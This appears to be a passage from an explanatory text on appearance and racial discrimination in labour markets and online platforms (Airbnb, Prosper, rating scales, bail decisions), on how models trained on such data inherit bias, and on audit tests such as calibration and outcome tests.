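With equal weights, beauty has a larger effect on earnings than on any measure of productivity, as employer taste predicts. The difference disappears when Bortnikova and colleagues adjust for publication bias and other features of the studies, so it is not good evidence for taste. The adjusted effects match at 4.3%, but this is not strong evidence against taste either, because the two averages mostly come from different people in different jobs. Testing for taste requires measuring pay and output for the same workers. Mobius and Rosenblat did that and found that better-looking workers were paid more but did not produce more.

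In some trades, the distinction between customers' taste and workers' productivity can mean little. Sex workers' clients pay for looks, so the clients' taste makes better-looking workers more productive.

### What an image model picks up from a face

Software can now score a face in seconds, so researchers no longer need panels of raters, and firms can score every applicant who supplies a photograph. The score may reflect something about the person, an observer's stereotype, or how the market has treated people with similar faces.

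Malik, Singh and Srinivasan (2024), in *When Does Beauty Pay?*, compared attractive and plain MBA graduates 15 years after their degrees. The data covered more than 43,000 people, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Physical appearance remains an asset at the workplace* (2025). One model scored the attractiveness of each profile picture and morphed the picture to estimate how the person looked in other years. Another ranked jobs by the moves people made between them, assuming that people usually leave a job for a better one. Attractive graduates held more desirable jobs, with a premium of 2.4%, or $2,508 a year. INFORMS, the paper's publisher, put the gap between men and women in the same group at about $10,000 in its release *New Study Unveils Career Impact of Attractiveness*.

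Malik and colleagues estimated that the best-looking tenth earned more than 11% extra, or $5,528 a year. The 2.4% and 11% premiums cannot both be shares of the same salary, because $2,508 is 2.4% of about $104,500 and $5,528 is 11% of about $50,000. The dollar figures are probably more reliable.

The premium was larger for managers than for people in technical jobs, as one would expect from the Berea results. The attractiveness score reflects an observer's opinion and the job ranking reflects the market's response, so neither shows whether attractive managers manage better. Success may also make people look better in photographs, since a well-paid manager can afford a good photographer and a good dentist, and morphing a single photograph cannot correct for that.

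Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, tried to measure personality instead of beauty. They used an algorithm that another team had trained on photographs of volunteers and their answers to a personality questionnaire. It scores a face on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Because it learned from the volunteers' descriptions of themselves, the algorithm is trained to predict personality itself, though it is often wrong. Its scores correlate with the questionnaire answers at between 0.14 and 0.36. If the scores follow bell curves, the algorithm will correctly pick which of two strangers reported more of a trait 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

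Guenzel and colleagues ran the algorithm on the LinkedIn pictures of about 97,000 MBA graduates and used the five scores to predict each person's pay in their first job after the degree. The pay gap between the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" personalities and the fifth with the least desirable was 8.4% for men and 11.8% for women. It fell to 4.3% and 4.7% after controlling for race, attractiveness, age, business school and features of the photograph. The pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women.

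"Desirable" means whichever combination of scores went with higher pay in the data. If interviewers distrust a certain kind of jaw, and the algorithm associates that jaw with low conscientiousness, their distrust will help make low conscientiousness count as undesirable. The data company also estimated pay from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, so two colleagues with the same details get the same figure even if the firm pays the better-looking one more. The results therefore describe which jobs people get, and these depend partly on interviewers who see the same face the algorithm analyzes.

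Guenzel and colleagues give three reasons why a face might carry information about personality. Genes affect both, and so do hormones before and after birth. The third reason is that other people's reactions to a face can shape character. Strangers tend to see someone with a babyish face as warm and naive, and the person may become more agreeable in response. In that case the algorithm would be detecting a real trait that other people's stereotype helped to create.

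The algorithm gave similar scores to pictures of the same people taken about eight years apart, which supports its consistency. But a face that stays the same will get the same score whether or not the score reflects character. A better test would compare the pay of graduates who gave the same questionnaire answers. If their pay still varied with the face score, employers would probably be responding to the face, or to something else that it reveals.

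Gizmodo compared the work to phrenology, the discredited practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. Guenzel and colleagues themselves call reading personality from faces a basic form of statistical discrimination, and they do not recommend it for hiring. They point out that even if a firm adjusted such a tool to select equal shares of every race and sex, it would still reject some white men because of their faces. Someone who worked hard to become more conscientious would keep the same face and the same score. In the 2026 version of the paper, they report that people move into occupations that value their personality traits and earn more when their traits match the job. This suggests that the higher pay reflects productivity, but the same pattern would appear if recruiters chose people who looked suited to the job.

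### Beauty filters

If two pictures show the same person, a difference in an image model's answers cannot reflect a difference in character. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) used such pictures to test seven multimodal models, which are language models that can also read images. The pictures were photographs of 462 people in identical clothes with neutral expressions, and a second copy of each with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive after filtering and none less attractive.

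Gulati and colleagues asked the models to choose between two descriptions of each picture, such as "confident" and "insecure", for 91 pairs of descriptions. They presented the options in every order and repeated each question three times, for a total of about seven million prompts. The filter changed the pattern of answers in 83.8% of model-and-question combinations (the paper's abstract gives 86.2%). For the 33 questions that paired a good trait with a bad one, the share was 92.6%, and in nearly all of those the filtered faces got the good trait more often.

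These models had learned a stereotype from human-made text and pictures, the same one that misled the employers in Tucumán. They also linked men's faces with jobs such as engineering and women's with jobs such as nursing, and in five of the seven models, differences between the sexes were stronger for the filtered pictures.

The percentages measure how often the filter made a detectable difference, not how large it was. The models were small and are now old, and they could not decline to judge, so the results do not show how a current system would behave in a real hiring tool. A filter may also make a face look younger, so some of the effect may come from age.

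The home-repair platform could run the same test on its own model by applying a beauty filter to the plumbers' profile photographs and predicting their ratings again. Because the filter doesn't change the quality of a plumber's work, any rise in the predicted ratings would show that the model responds to looks. To find out whether customers do too, the platform would have to show some customers the filtered photographs and others the originals, then compare their ratings of the same plumber's work.

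## Discrimination by guests, buyers and lenders on online platforms

Researchers have tested for discrimination by running experiments on real websites. They have asked Airbnb hosts for rooms under different names, and sold identical music players shown in hands of different skin colours. Where they could not experiment, they have compared existing prices, loans and ratings, which makes it harder to rule out real differences in what people are offering.

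### Prices and refusals on Airbnb

Airbnb lets people rent out their homes, or rooms in them, for short stays. Guests see the host's first name and usually a photograph, so they can discriminate by race, and hosts can do the same when a guest asks to book.

Edelman and Luca's *Digital Discrimination* (2014) uses the prices that New York hosts were asking in July 2012. Black hosts asked about $107 a night on average, and other hosts about $144. Paid online workers judged each host's race from the profile picture, and others rated how nice each home looked in its photographs. Among homes of similar size, appearance and guest ratings, non-Black hosts still charged about 12% more.

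Edelman and Luca concede that the homes may have differed in ways they did not measure. This is a serious objection, because adjusting for size and guest ratings had already cut the gap by about half, and better measurements might have cut it further. Airbnb declined to share its data, so the researchers could not tell whether Black hosts would have lost bookings by charging more. They also could not separate guests who dislike Black hosts from guests who expect their homes to be worse.

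Edelman, Luca and Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, avoided the problem of unmeasured differences by running an experiment on how hosts treat guests. In July 2015 they asked about 6,400 hosts in five American cities whether a home was free on a weekend about eight weeks later. The messages came from 20 guest accounts with no photographs, identical except that half had distinctively Black names and half distinctively white ones. Hosts said yes to about 50% of the guests with white names and 42% of those with Black names. Because the guests were randomly assigned to hosts, the hosts must have been reacting to the names.

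The experiment does not show why hosts reacted to the names, which can suggest social class as well as race. If hosts disliked the company of Black people, those who share their home with the guest should discriminate more, but the racial gap was about the same for shared homes and whole ones. The gap was close to zero among the 29% of hosts with a recent review from a Black guest. These hosts may have learned from experience that their fears were wrong, or they may have accepted Black guests earlier because they never objected to them.

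Refusing a guest cost hosts money. The median price among hosts who turned the researchers down or never replied was $163, or $158 after Airbnb's 3% fee. If 59.4% of these hosts found another guest, the expected loss was (1 − 0.594) × $158 = $64. Counting homes that had disappeared from the site as empty raises the loss to $98. Becker would interpret this loss as what hosts paid to act on a prejudice, but a host who expected damage to the furniture might give up the same amount. Airbnb insured hosts' property at the time, which makes that fear less reasonable, but hosts may still have had it.

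### Gaps that shrink as reviews arrive

Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret introduced a way to separate these motives in a 2001 paper on wages, using years of experience in place of repeated tests. As employers learn about a worker, a gap that comes from missing information should shrink. Altonji and Pierret found little sign of this in racial wage gaps. But years of experience are a poor measure of what an employer knows, because workers' skills also change over that time.

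An apartment changes little, and Airbnb shows how many reviews it has. Laouénan and Rathelot (2022), in *Can Information Reduce Ethnic Discrimination?*, used this to study hosts from ethnic minorities in 19 cities in Europe and North America. They classed hosts as minority if they had Arabic, Muslim or sub-Saharan African first names or, in North America, if they looked African American in their photographs. Within the same neighbourhood, minority hosts charged 3.2% less for comparable listings.

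The researchers assume that guests judge the part of a listing's quality they cannot see by combining its reviews with the average for the host's group:

estimate = (K × average review + ρ × group mean) / (K + ρ)

Here K is the number of reviews, and ρ is the number at which the reviews and the group mean count equally. This is Aigner and Cain's formula with reviews in place of a test score. The 2017 draft of *Ethnic Discrimination on an Online Marketplace of Vacation Rentals* estimates ρ at about nine, so the group mean has half the weight after nine reviews and a quarter after 27.

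If guests simply dislike minority hosts, the model predicts that the price gap stays the same however many reviews arrive. The draft reports these gaps:

| Number of reviews | Gap between listings with the same rating | Gap ignoring ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 5 to 19 | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| 20 to 49 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 1.1% | 2.3% |

Among listings with the same rating, the price gap shrinks as reviews accumulate until it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The column that ignores ratings shows whether guests' beliefs were accurate. Suppose quality that guests can't see before reviews makes minority hosts' listings worth 2% less on average, but guests think they are worth 4% less. Before any reviews, the gap is 4%. After hundreds of reviews, guests know the quality of every listing, so minority hosts' listings cost 2% less on average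 but the same as other listings with the same rating. The overall gap has shrunk by 2 points, which is the size of the guests' mistake. If guests had been right from the start, reviews would have changed the prices of individual listings but not the average gap.

In the published version, Laouénan and Rathelot attribute the whole 3.2% gap to statistical discrimination. They attribute 2.5 points of it to guests' mistaken beliefs, leaving about 0.7 points for real differences in average quality. In the draft, 2.5 is instead the total for statistical discrimination, and only about half of it comes from mistaken beliefs. Between the two versions, the researchers dropped listings that never got a review and added data from November 2017, according to the online appendix. The finding that information matters holds in both versions, but the split between accurate and mistaken beliefs changed, so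 the 2.5 points should not be treated as precise.

### Other explanations for the shrinking gap

In the draft, the share of listings with minority hosts stays at 5.3 to 5.4% as reviews accumulate. It would fall if weak minority listings had disappeared before they could collect many reviews, leaving only the best. Minority hosts were also no more likely to leave the site than other hosts with similar listings. The researchers also followed individual listings over time and found that a listing's price rose faster with each review if its host belonged to a minority.

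A host who earns little elsewhere may accept a lower price. But such a host should also put more effort into renting, and so attract more guests than other hosts charging the same price. Judging by new reviews, which the researchers used as a stand-in for bookings, minority hosts had no more guests than other hosts charging the same price.

Unmeasured quality is still a problem when guests can see it. If guests notice in the photographs that a flat is gloomy but the researchers do not record this, the flat's price is lower at every number of reviews, and the model cannot distinguish this from dislike of the host. This matters for Edelman and Luca's estimate, which has no review history to test it against. In the 2017 draft, African American hosts charged 31% less than others in the same city, but only 1.3% less after the researchers adjusted for the neighbourhood and the listing's features.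 The comparison is loose because the cities and years differ, but it suggests that much of the 12% gap in New York came from location and other features. Those features may themselves result from housing discrimination.

Guests' ratings could be biased too. If guests rate minority hosts lower for the same quality, a minority host's listing rated 4.5 is better than a majority host's listing rated 4.5, and its price may rise faster for that reason. Laouénan and Rathelot tested this by checking whether guests with Arabic or Muslim names gave hosts with such names better ratings than other guests did, and found no difference. However, both groups of guests could share a bias against these hosts, and the test leaves out African American hosts.

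Dislike may also not take a constant percentage off the price. A flat with a hundred good reviews may attract more guests than it has nights to sell, so the host can fill it with people who do not care about the host's ethnicity. Dislike would then lower the prices of new listings more than those of established ones, and some of the shrinkage in the price gap would come from taste. The evidence that guests discriminate because they lack information is good, but it does not prove that no guest is prejudiced.

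Evidence from other sites is mixed. *No matter what the name, we're all the same?* (Abramova, 2022) cites research on eBay auctions that found racial price differences only for sellers with low feedback scores, which again suggests that missing information explains the gap. In Abramova's own experiment, Europeans chose between imaginary shared car journeys that varied in price, reviews, the driver's experience, and the names of the driver and a fellow passenger. People were less willing to book with a male driver who had a Middle Eastern name, or when a man with such a name had already reserved a seat. Good information and discounts only partly offset this. Abramova assumes that the rest is taste because nothing suggests that drivers' quality varies by ethnicity, but participants could wrongly believe that it does. Their choices also had no real consequences.

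### Hands holding iPods

Unlike flats, new iPods of the same model are identical. In *The Visible Hand*, Doleac and Stein (2013) advertised iPods on local classified-ad sites across the United States over a year. Each advertisement showed the iPod in a dark-skinned hand, a light-skinned hand, or a light-skinned hand with a tattooed wrist. An early version of the paper reports that Black sellers received 13% fewer responses and 17% fewer offers than white sellers. The offers they received were also lower, and buyers' messages showed less trust.

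Because the iPods were the same, differences in quality can't explain the gap. But buyers had to bring cash to meet a stranger, and might have worried that the iPod was stolen or that the seller would rob them. Doleac and Stein included the tattoo because it might prompt similar worries without indicating a different race, and its effect was about as large. That fits statistical discrimination, though some buyers may just dislike tattoos.

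The differences between places give some support to both inference and prejudice as explanations. Black sellers did worst where property crime and racial isolation were high, which fits buyers who infer risk from race. They also did worse where few people were selling iPods, but in markets with at least 20 other iPod advertisements, according to the University of Virginia, they got as many offers as white sellers and equally good best offers. Becker's theory predicts something similar, because a seller needs only one unprejudiced buyer, and a busy market is more likely to contain one. However, only 18% of the advertisements ran in such markets, and busy markets are probably in larger cities, whose buyers may differ in other ways.

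### Loans and their returns

On Prosper, an American lending site, people can attach a photograph when they ask strangers for loans. In *What's in a Picture?* (2011), Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor compared requests with pictures of Black and white borrowers. Lenders funded about 9% of white borrowers' requests and 6% of Black borrowers', according to Edelman and colleagues, and Black borrowers who got loans paid higher interest.

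Loans offer a check that house prices and star ratings do not, because the lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid. Suppose lenders want to earn 6% a year after losses. Loans to group A lose 6% a year to defaults, so lenders charge 12%. Loans to group B lose 8%. What lenders charge group B depends on their motives:

| Lenders | Interest charged to group B | Return after defaults |
|---|---|---|
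| Judge accurately and have no preference | 14% | 6% |
| Dislike lending to group B | 16% | 8% |
| Prefer lending to group B, or underestimate its defaults | 13% | 5% |

Lenders who dislike group B lend to its members only if the return is high enough to compensate, so prejudice should make loans to group B unusually profitable. On Prosper, loans to Black borrowers earned less than loans to comparable white borrowers (bottom row). Black borrowers paid more interest, but the difference did not cover their higher rate of default. Laouénan and Rathelot summarize Pope and Sydnor's results as consistent with accurate statistical discrimination against Black borrowers combined with taste-based discrimination against white borrowers. Lenders who knew that Black borrowers defaulted more often but underestimated the difference would produce the same returns.

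The returns are therefore evidence against the explanation that lenders simply disliked Black borrowers, even though lenders turned them down more often. They do not show that the borrowers were treated fairly. A Black borrower who would have repaid still faced a higher chance of refusal, and some of the extra defaults may come from discrimination elsewhere that led to lower pay or less secure jobs. A higher interest rate also raises the monthly payments, which can itself cause a borrower to default.

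Enrichetta Ravina found that attractive borrowers on the same site got loans more easily and on better terms than others with similar finances. The same check applies to these loans. If attractive borrowers pay 1 percentage point less interest but default as often as others, lenders earn 1 point less on them. Lenders might accept that because they enjoy helping attractive people, or they might wrongly think attractive people are more trustworthy, as the participants in the emlyon experiment did. Lenders' returns would show the loss but not which of the two caused it.

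### Stars, thumbs and restaurant scores

The best evidence on how the rating scale affects prejudice comes from a home-services platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun, Demetrius Humes and Katherine DeCelles reported the change in *Nature* in 2025. Before the change, white workers were 3.9% more likely to get five stars. The gap in average ratings was only 0.07 stars, but non-white workers earned 91 cents for each dollar white workers earned, because a tenth of a star or less could move a worker into a lower pay band. After the change, 95.9% of white workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-white workers' were positive, according to Franklin's *Racial earning gap in gig work eliminated through new rating system*, and the pay gap disappeared.

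Botelho and colleagues think a five-star scale lets raters make small deductions that they can excuse. A mildly prejudiced customer can give four stars and still feel that the rating was good, but would find it hard to justify a thumbs-down for someone who fixed the tap. The platform's records alone cannot confirm this explanation, because the new thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale also hides small, real differences in quality.

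To address this, the experiments held the work constant. The researchers measured participants' modern racism, psychologists' term for a reluctance to acknowledge racial inequality. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that participants with more of it gave non-white workers lower ratings on the five-star scale, and that the two-point scale weakened this link. In another version, participants kept the five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those with stronger racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favourably than similar participants who did not get the instruction. Ratings therefore depend on what customers think they are being asked as well as on the number of options. A platform that wants more detail could ask several yes-or-no questions, such as whether the worker arrived on time and whether the repair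 held.

Participants in an online experiment may guess its purpose and hide their prejudice. This is one reason the researchers value the platform's own data, which includes nearly 70,000 ratings.

Restaurant ratings offer a different kind of check, because customers do not choose their servers. Masoud Kamalahmadi and colleagues linked 259,281 completed surveys from 2016 to 1.46 million meal orders. Only 18% of customers answered the survey, scoring from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the restaurant. Brookings reports that the restaurants assigned tables to servers in rotation, so each server met a similar mix of customers. After adjusting for experience, speed, sales skills and how busy the restaurant was, the researchers found that white women and minority servers of both sexes scored 1.0 to 1.3% below white men.

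That is about a tenth of a point for a typical server, who averaged 8.75. The loss moves such a server from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, which can mean fewer or worse shifts. The true racial gap may be larger, because the researchers inferred race from names with software that is right about three-quarters of the time, and misclassifying servers makes the groups look more alike than they are.

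The data did not include servers' accents or manner, which might affect the service and differ between groups, so the researchers compared members of the restaurant's loyalty programme with other customers. Both kinds of customer met the same servers, so a difference in manner should affect them alike, but regulars should rely less on stereotypes because they know the staff. This is the shrinking-gap method with familiarity in place of reviews. The researchers attributed the racial gap to uncertainty about the service, and the gap between men and women to beliefs about status that more information would not change.

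Statistical discrimination is an odd explanation for a score that customers give after the meal, when they have already seen the service. It makes sense only if their expectations affect what they notice or remember. Regulars may also be less prejudiced than other customers, which would shrink the gap even if no one learned anything.

The researchers also held each server's past ratings constant, reasoning that these already reflect skill, and still found gaps. This is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks because, by Aigner and Cain's formula, the best prediction of the next score still gives some weight to the group mean. If the groups differed in average skill, a gap would therefore remain even if customers were fair. That gap would nearly disappear with hundreds of past ratings per server, but it could be substantial with a few dozen.

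### What a model would learn from each site

Prices, offers and loan decisions reflect choices people made before they knew the outcome. A model trained on them copies those people's mistaken beliefs and dislikes. Repayments and ratings come afterwards, so a model trained on them can correct mistaken beliefs, although a rating also reflects any prejudice the rater had.

The median Airbnb price in the 2017 draft was €109 a night. A pricing tool trained on past prices, with hosts' names and photographs among its inputs, would reproduce the 3.2% gap by recommending about €105.50 to a new minority host for a flat that it would price at €109 for someone else. If the number of reviews were also an input, the tool would learn that the gap fades as guests learn about each listing, but every new minority host would still start with the discount. A model that ranked new listings by the ratings guests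 give after their stays would do better. If Laouénan and Rathelot are right, it would place minority hosts' listings 2.5 points closer to the others than guests' own beliefs do, and the extra stays would bring the reviews that correct those beliefs.

A booking site might train a model on hosts' past refusals to predict the chance that a host will accept the guest who is searching, and rank listings by that chance. If the guest's name were an input, hosts who refuse Black guests would move down the page for Black guests only. These guests would get fewer refusals but a smaller choice of homes, and the site would gradually record fewer of the refusals that reveal the discrimination.

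A pricing tool trained on the iPod offers would suggest a lower price when the photograph shows a dark-skinned hand, although the seller's race is unrelated to whether the iPod works. Removing the photographs would solve the problem completely in this case because the advertisements were otherwise identical. In ordinary sellers' advertisements, descriptions and neighbourhoods would still be proxies for race.

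On Prosper, a model trained on which requests lenders funded would copy the funding gap between 9% and 6%. A model trained on repayment would instead show that lenders had charged Black borrowers too little for their risk. A lender that used it to equalize returns would raise their interest rates, from 13% to 14% for group B in the invented example. The more accurate prediction would leave Black borrowers worse off, just as telling employers the true average scores in the maths experiment increased the penalty for women. The model's training data would also lack repayment outcomes for borrowers whom lenders rejected.

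A model trained on the home-services platform's old star ratings would predict lower ratings for non-white workers, while one trained on the new thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would predict almost equal ones. Switching the scale does not fix the old model, so the platform has to train a new one without the past star averages, which would carry over part of the gap. Thumbs ratings also carry less information about each worker. It takes about 430 rated jobs per worker to distinguish one who satisfies 95% of customers from one who satisfies 90%, and until then the model has to rely on data from similar workers. That is less of a concern when the groups' average ratings are nearly the same.

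If the restaurant chain trained a scheduling model on survey scores, a difference of a tenth of a point would determine who gets the busy Friday shift. Brookings recommends combining scores with sales, order accuracy and how quickly tables turn over. Customers' feelings about a server have little effect on order accuracy, but they do affect sales, since a diner who is uncomfortable with a server may skip dessert.

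## What audits can and cannot tell apart

An auditor may find that the home-repair platform's model predicts lower ratings for group B and want to know why. A low prediction for a plumber in group B could come from customer prejudice that the model copied, an accurate inference from group membership, a mistaken assumption about the group, or a real effect on the plumber's work, such as worse repairs because firms refused them an apprenticeship. Economists and computer scientists offer several families of tests, most of them designed to detect prejudice in loan officers, judges or police officers.

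### Selection rates

The simplest audit divides one group's selection rate by another's. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 80% as initial evidence of disparate impact, and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*). With its cutoff at 4.5 stars, the platform keeps about 91% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.55, so it fails the four-fifths rule.

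It would fail by the same margin in all four situations, because the ratio uses only the decisions, not the reasons for them. The ratio also depends on the cutoff. With the same model and predictions but a cutoff of 4.3 stars, the platform would keep 99.6% of group A and 91% of group B. The resulting ratio of 0.91 passes, although a B worker is still more than 20 times as likely as an A worker to lose their work.

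Auditors often try to narrow down the cause of a disparity by comparing people who are alike in other respects. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, call this a benchmark test. A bank's auditor might compare Black and white applicants with the same credit score, income and savings. If the loan officer also considered something the auditor has no record of, such as job history, a difference in job history between the two groups will look like discrimination.

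Adjusting for too much causes the opposite error, which *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls included-variable bias. Suppose customers have for years given group B plumbers lower ratings than their work deserved. An auditor who compares A and B plumbers with the same past star average will find little difference in the model's predictions for them, because the past average already includes that penalty.

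In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) avoided both errors when studying New York City's bail judges, who decide which defendants to release before trial. The courts assign judges almost at random, so every judge gets a similar mix of defendants. The most lenient judges release nearly everyone, so their cases show roughly how often each racial group as a whole commits misconduct after release. Two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained after accounting for risk. A platform could do something similar by giving jobs to a random sample of workers below its cutoff and measuring their repairs.

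### Calibration and error rates

Computer scientists more often audit a model's accuracy. A model is calibrated by group if people with the same prediction have the same average outcome regardless of group. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same outcome, the model makes mistakes equally often in each group.

An accurate model will usually fail one of the two. Suppose the platform's model estimates that each worker has either an 80% or a 30% chance of satisfying customers, and these figures are correct in both groups. In group A, 60 of every 100 workers get the higher figure, and in group B 40 do. The platform keeps only the workers with the higher figure.

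| Of every 100 workers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would satisfy customers | 60 | 50 |
| Would satisfy customers, but the platform rejects them | 12 | 18 |
| Share of good workers rejected | 20% | 36% |

The model is calibrated, yet a good B worker is nearly twice as likely as a good A worker to lose their place. The same conflict arose in a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalized odds, and its maker Northpointe replied that the score was calibrated. As *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) recounts, researchers then proved that no score can satisfy both conditions unless it makes no errors or the groups have the same outcome rate. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated model can equalize one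 kind of error, but does no better than an existing model with some of its predictions randomized. Unequal error rates are poor evidence of prejudice because accurate inference produces them too.

Calibration checks catch mistaken beliefs, such as a group average taken from the wrong city, as long as the firm keeps some of the workers it underrates and so continues to collect their ratings.

A model that has learned customers' prejudice can pass an audit that checks its predictions against their complaints. Suppose two groups of plumbers, A and B, each do 1,000 jobs and botch 100 of them. Customers complain about every botched job, and prejudiced customers also complain about 90 of group B's 900 sound repairs. A model that predicts complaints perfectly will flag 100 of group A's jobs and 190 of group B's. It is calibrated and makes no errors in either group when measured against complaints,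 but 90 of its 190 flags on group B are for sound repairs.

A calibration audit can lead a firm to put customers' prejudice back into its model. In the city where most A workers live in the north, the model without race predicted 4.66 stars for every worker there, but northern B workers averaged 4.50. An auditor would report that the model overrates them by 0.16 stars. If prejudice had lowered group B's ratings by 0.2 stars, their work deserved 4.70, and the original prediction of 4.66 was much closer to that than a corrected prediction of 4.50 would be.

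Some researchers calculate how much label error it would take to change an audit's conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) recalculates the COMPAS comparison assuming that white defendants actually reoffended as often as Black defendants did according to the records. This shows how much the conclusion depends on the labels, but not whether the assumption is true.

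*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) remarks that papers on fairness often admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. It proposes signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures separately how well people tell good from bad and how strict they are. The method needs the true answer for some cases. If inspectors checked a sample of repairs, the platform could estimate how often customers complain about each group's sound repairs. In the example, customers complain about 10% of group B's sound repairs and none of group A's, so they hold group B to a stricter standard.

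### Outcome tests and the people far from the cutoff

Becker proposed judging decision-makers by the outcomes of the people they select. If lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard than white applicants, the Black applicants who get loans should repay more often than the white applicants who do. If police searches of one group find drugs less often than searches of another, the police are probably searching the first group on weaker grounds.

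Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied this to highway searches in Maryland. Of the 1,582 searches in their 1999 working paper, 63% were of Black drivers and 29% of white drivers. Police found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The first two rates are too close to tell apart, so Knowles and colleagues concluded that the heavier searching of Black drivers was consistent with police trying to find as many drugs as possible. By the same reasoning, police searched Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds.

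Comparing search success rates can mislead because they are averages that include drivers any officer would search. Prejudice would affect the least suspicious drivers an officer searches. This problem is called inframarginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell the types apart. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, so their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. An outcome test would indicate bias against Black drivers, even though every driver faces the same threshold.

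Knowles and colleagues answered this problem by arguing that drivers respond to the police. If a group carries drugs more often, police search it more, and its members then carry less until searching them is no more likely to find drugs than searching anyone else. Eventually all drivers of a given race are equally likely to carry drugs, so the average driver is as likely to carry them as the borderline one. Simoiu and colleagues cite the criticism that this requires every driver to know how likely a search is. Dharmapala's reply, also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allows for offenders whom the police never see and for two levels of offence. With those changes, the same Maryland data are equally consistent with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice.

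The platform has the same problem. It applies the same 4.5-star cutoff to everyone, but the A workers it keeps average about 4.73 stars and the B workers about 4.62, because more of group B is close to the cutoff. An outcome test on ratings would suggest that the platform favours group B.

Simoiu and colleagues' remedy, the threshold test, estimates each group's spread of risk and its threshold together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that inframarginality could make the ordinary test misleading in practice. But the estimates depend on the shape the researcher assumes for the spread of risk, because very different combinations of spread and threshold can produce the same search and success rates. In one of their invented examples, officers search 71% of one group and 64% of another and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These rates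 are consistent with thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second, which disadvantage the first group, and also with thresholds of 30% and 25%, which disadvantage the second.

Gaebler and Goel offer a simpler test, which combines the outcome test with a comparison of selection rates. They conclude that lenders discriminate against a group only if its members get loans less often and repay them more often. They prove that this conclusion is right if the group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of repaying rises. This condition can fail when lenders find it easier to sort good risks from bad in one group. In an example Gaebler and Goel give, lenders lend to 50% of one group, 62% of whom repay, and to 38% of the other, 67% of whom repay. The combined test would find discrimination against the second group, even though the lenders apply the same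 50% threshold to everyone.

The condition held approximately in the data checked on lending, law school, bail and police stops. A test of 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies found widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

On the home-repair platform, the combined test gives the right answer if the auditor measures the right outcome. Measured in stars, the B workers the platform keeps do worse than the A workers it keeps, so the test finds no discrimination. But if customers dock group B 0.2 stars, the repairs of those B workers are really worth 4.82, compared with 4.73 for the A workers. The platform also keeps fewer B workers, so both halves of the test indicate discrimination. That result is correct, because a B worker has to do work worth 4.7 to stay on the platform, while an A worker needs only 4.5.

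### Comparing borderline cases

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2017), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, found a way to look at borderline defendants directly. Suppose a strict and a lenient judge each get 100 white and 100 Black defendants at random, and the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus ten more from each group. The figures for rearrests are invented:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | The ten extra defendants |
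|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants rearrested | 14 of 70 (20%) | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 4 of 10 |
| Black defendants rearrested | 14 of 60 (23%) | 16 of 70 (23%) | 2 of 10 |

The ten extra white defendants were twice as risky as the ten extra Black ones, so the judges set a stricter standard for Black defendants, even though the two judges' averages suggest no bias against them.

Arnold and colleagues studied 177 bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia. Among borderline defendants, white defendants were 18.0 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be rearrested before their cases ended. Comparing averages showed no bias, and neither did applying the method of Knowles and colleagues to the same data.

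They also looked for the source of the bias. Black and white judges were both biased against Black defendants, which is hard to explain by dislike of Black people. The bias was smaller among judges with more practice, such as Philadelphia's full-time judges, who heard an average of 6,239 cases a year. The researchers concluded that judges probably exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose, though the version published in 2018 calls the evidence suggestive. It is indirect, since experienced judges might also be less biased because prejudiced judges leave the job sooner.

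*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) shows that if judges predict misconduct accurately and apply one risk threshold to everyone, borderline defendants of every race must be equally risky. A difference in their risk therefore rules out accurate statistical discrimination, but it could come from either racial dislike or mistaken beliefs about risk. More detailed data can sometimes rule out dislike as the only explanation. A judge who predicts accurately but sets a stricter threshold for one race still ranks defendants within each race correctly, so each additional defendant released from that race should be riskier than the last. If the risk falls at some point, the judge is also ranking defendants wrongly.

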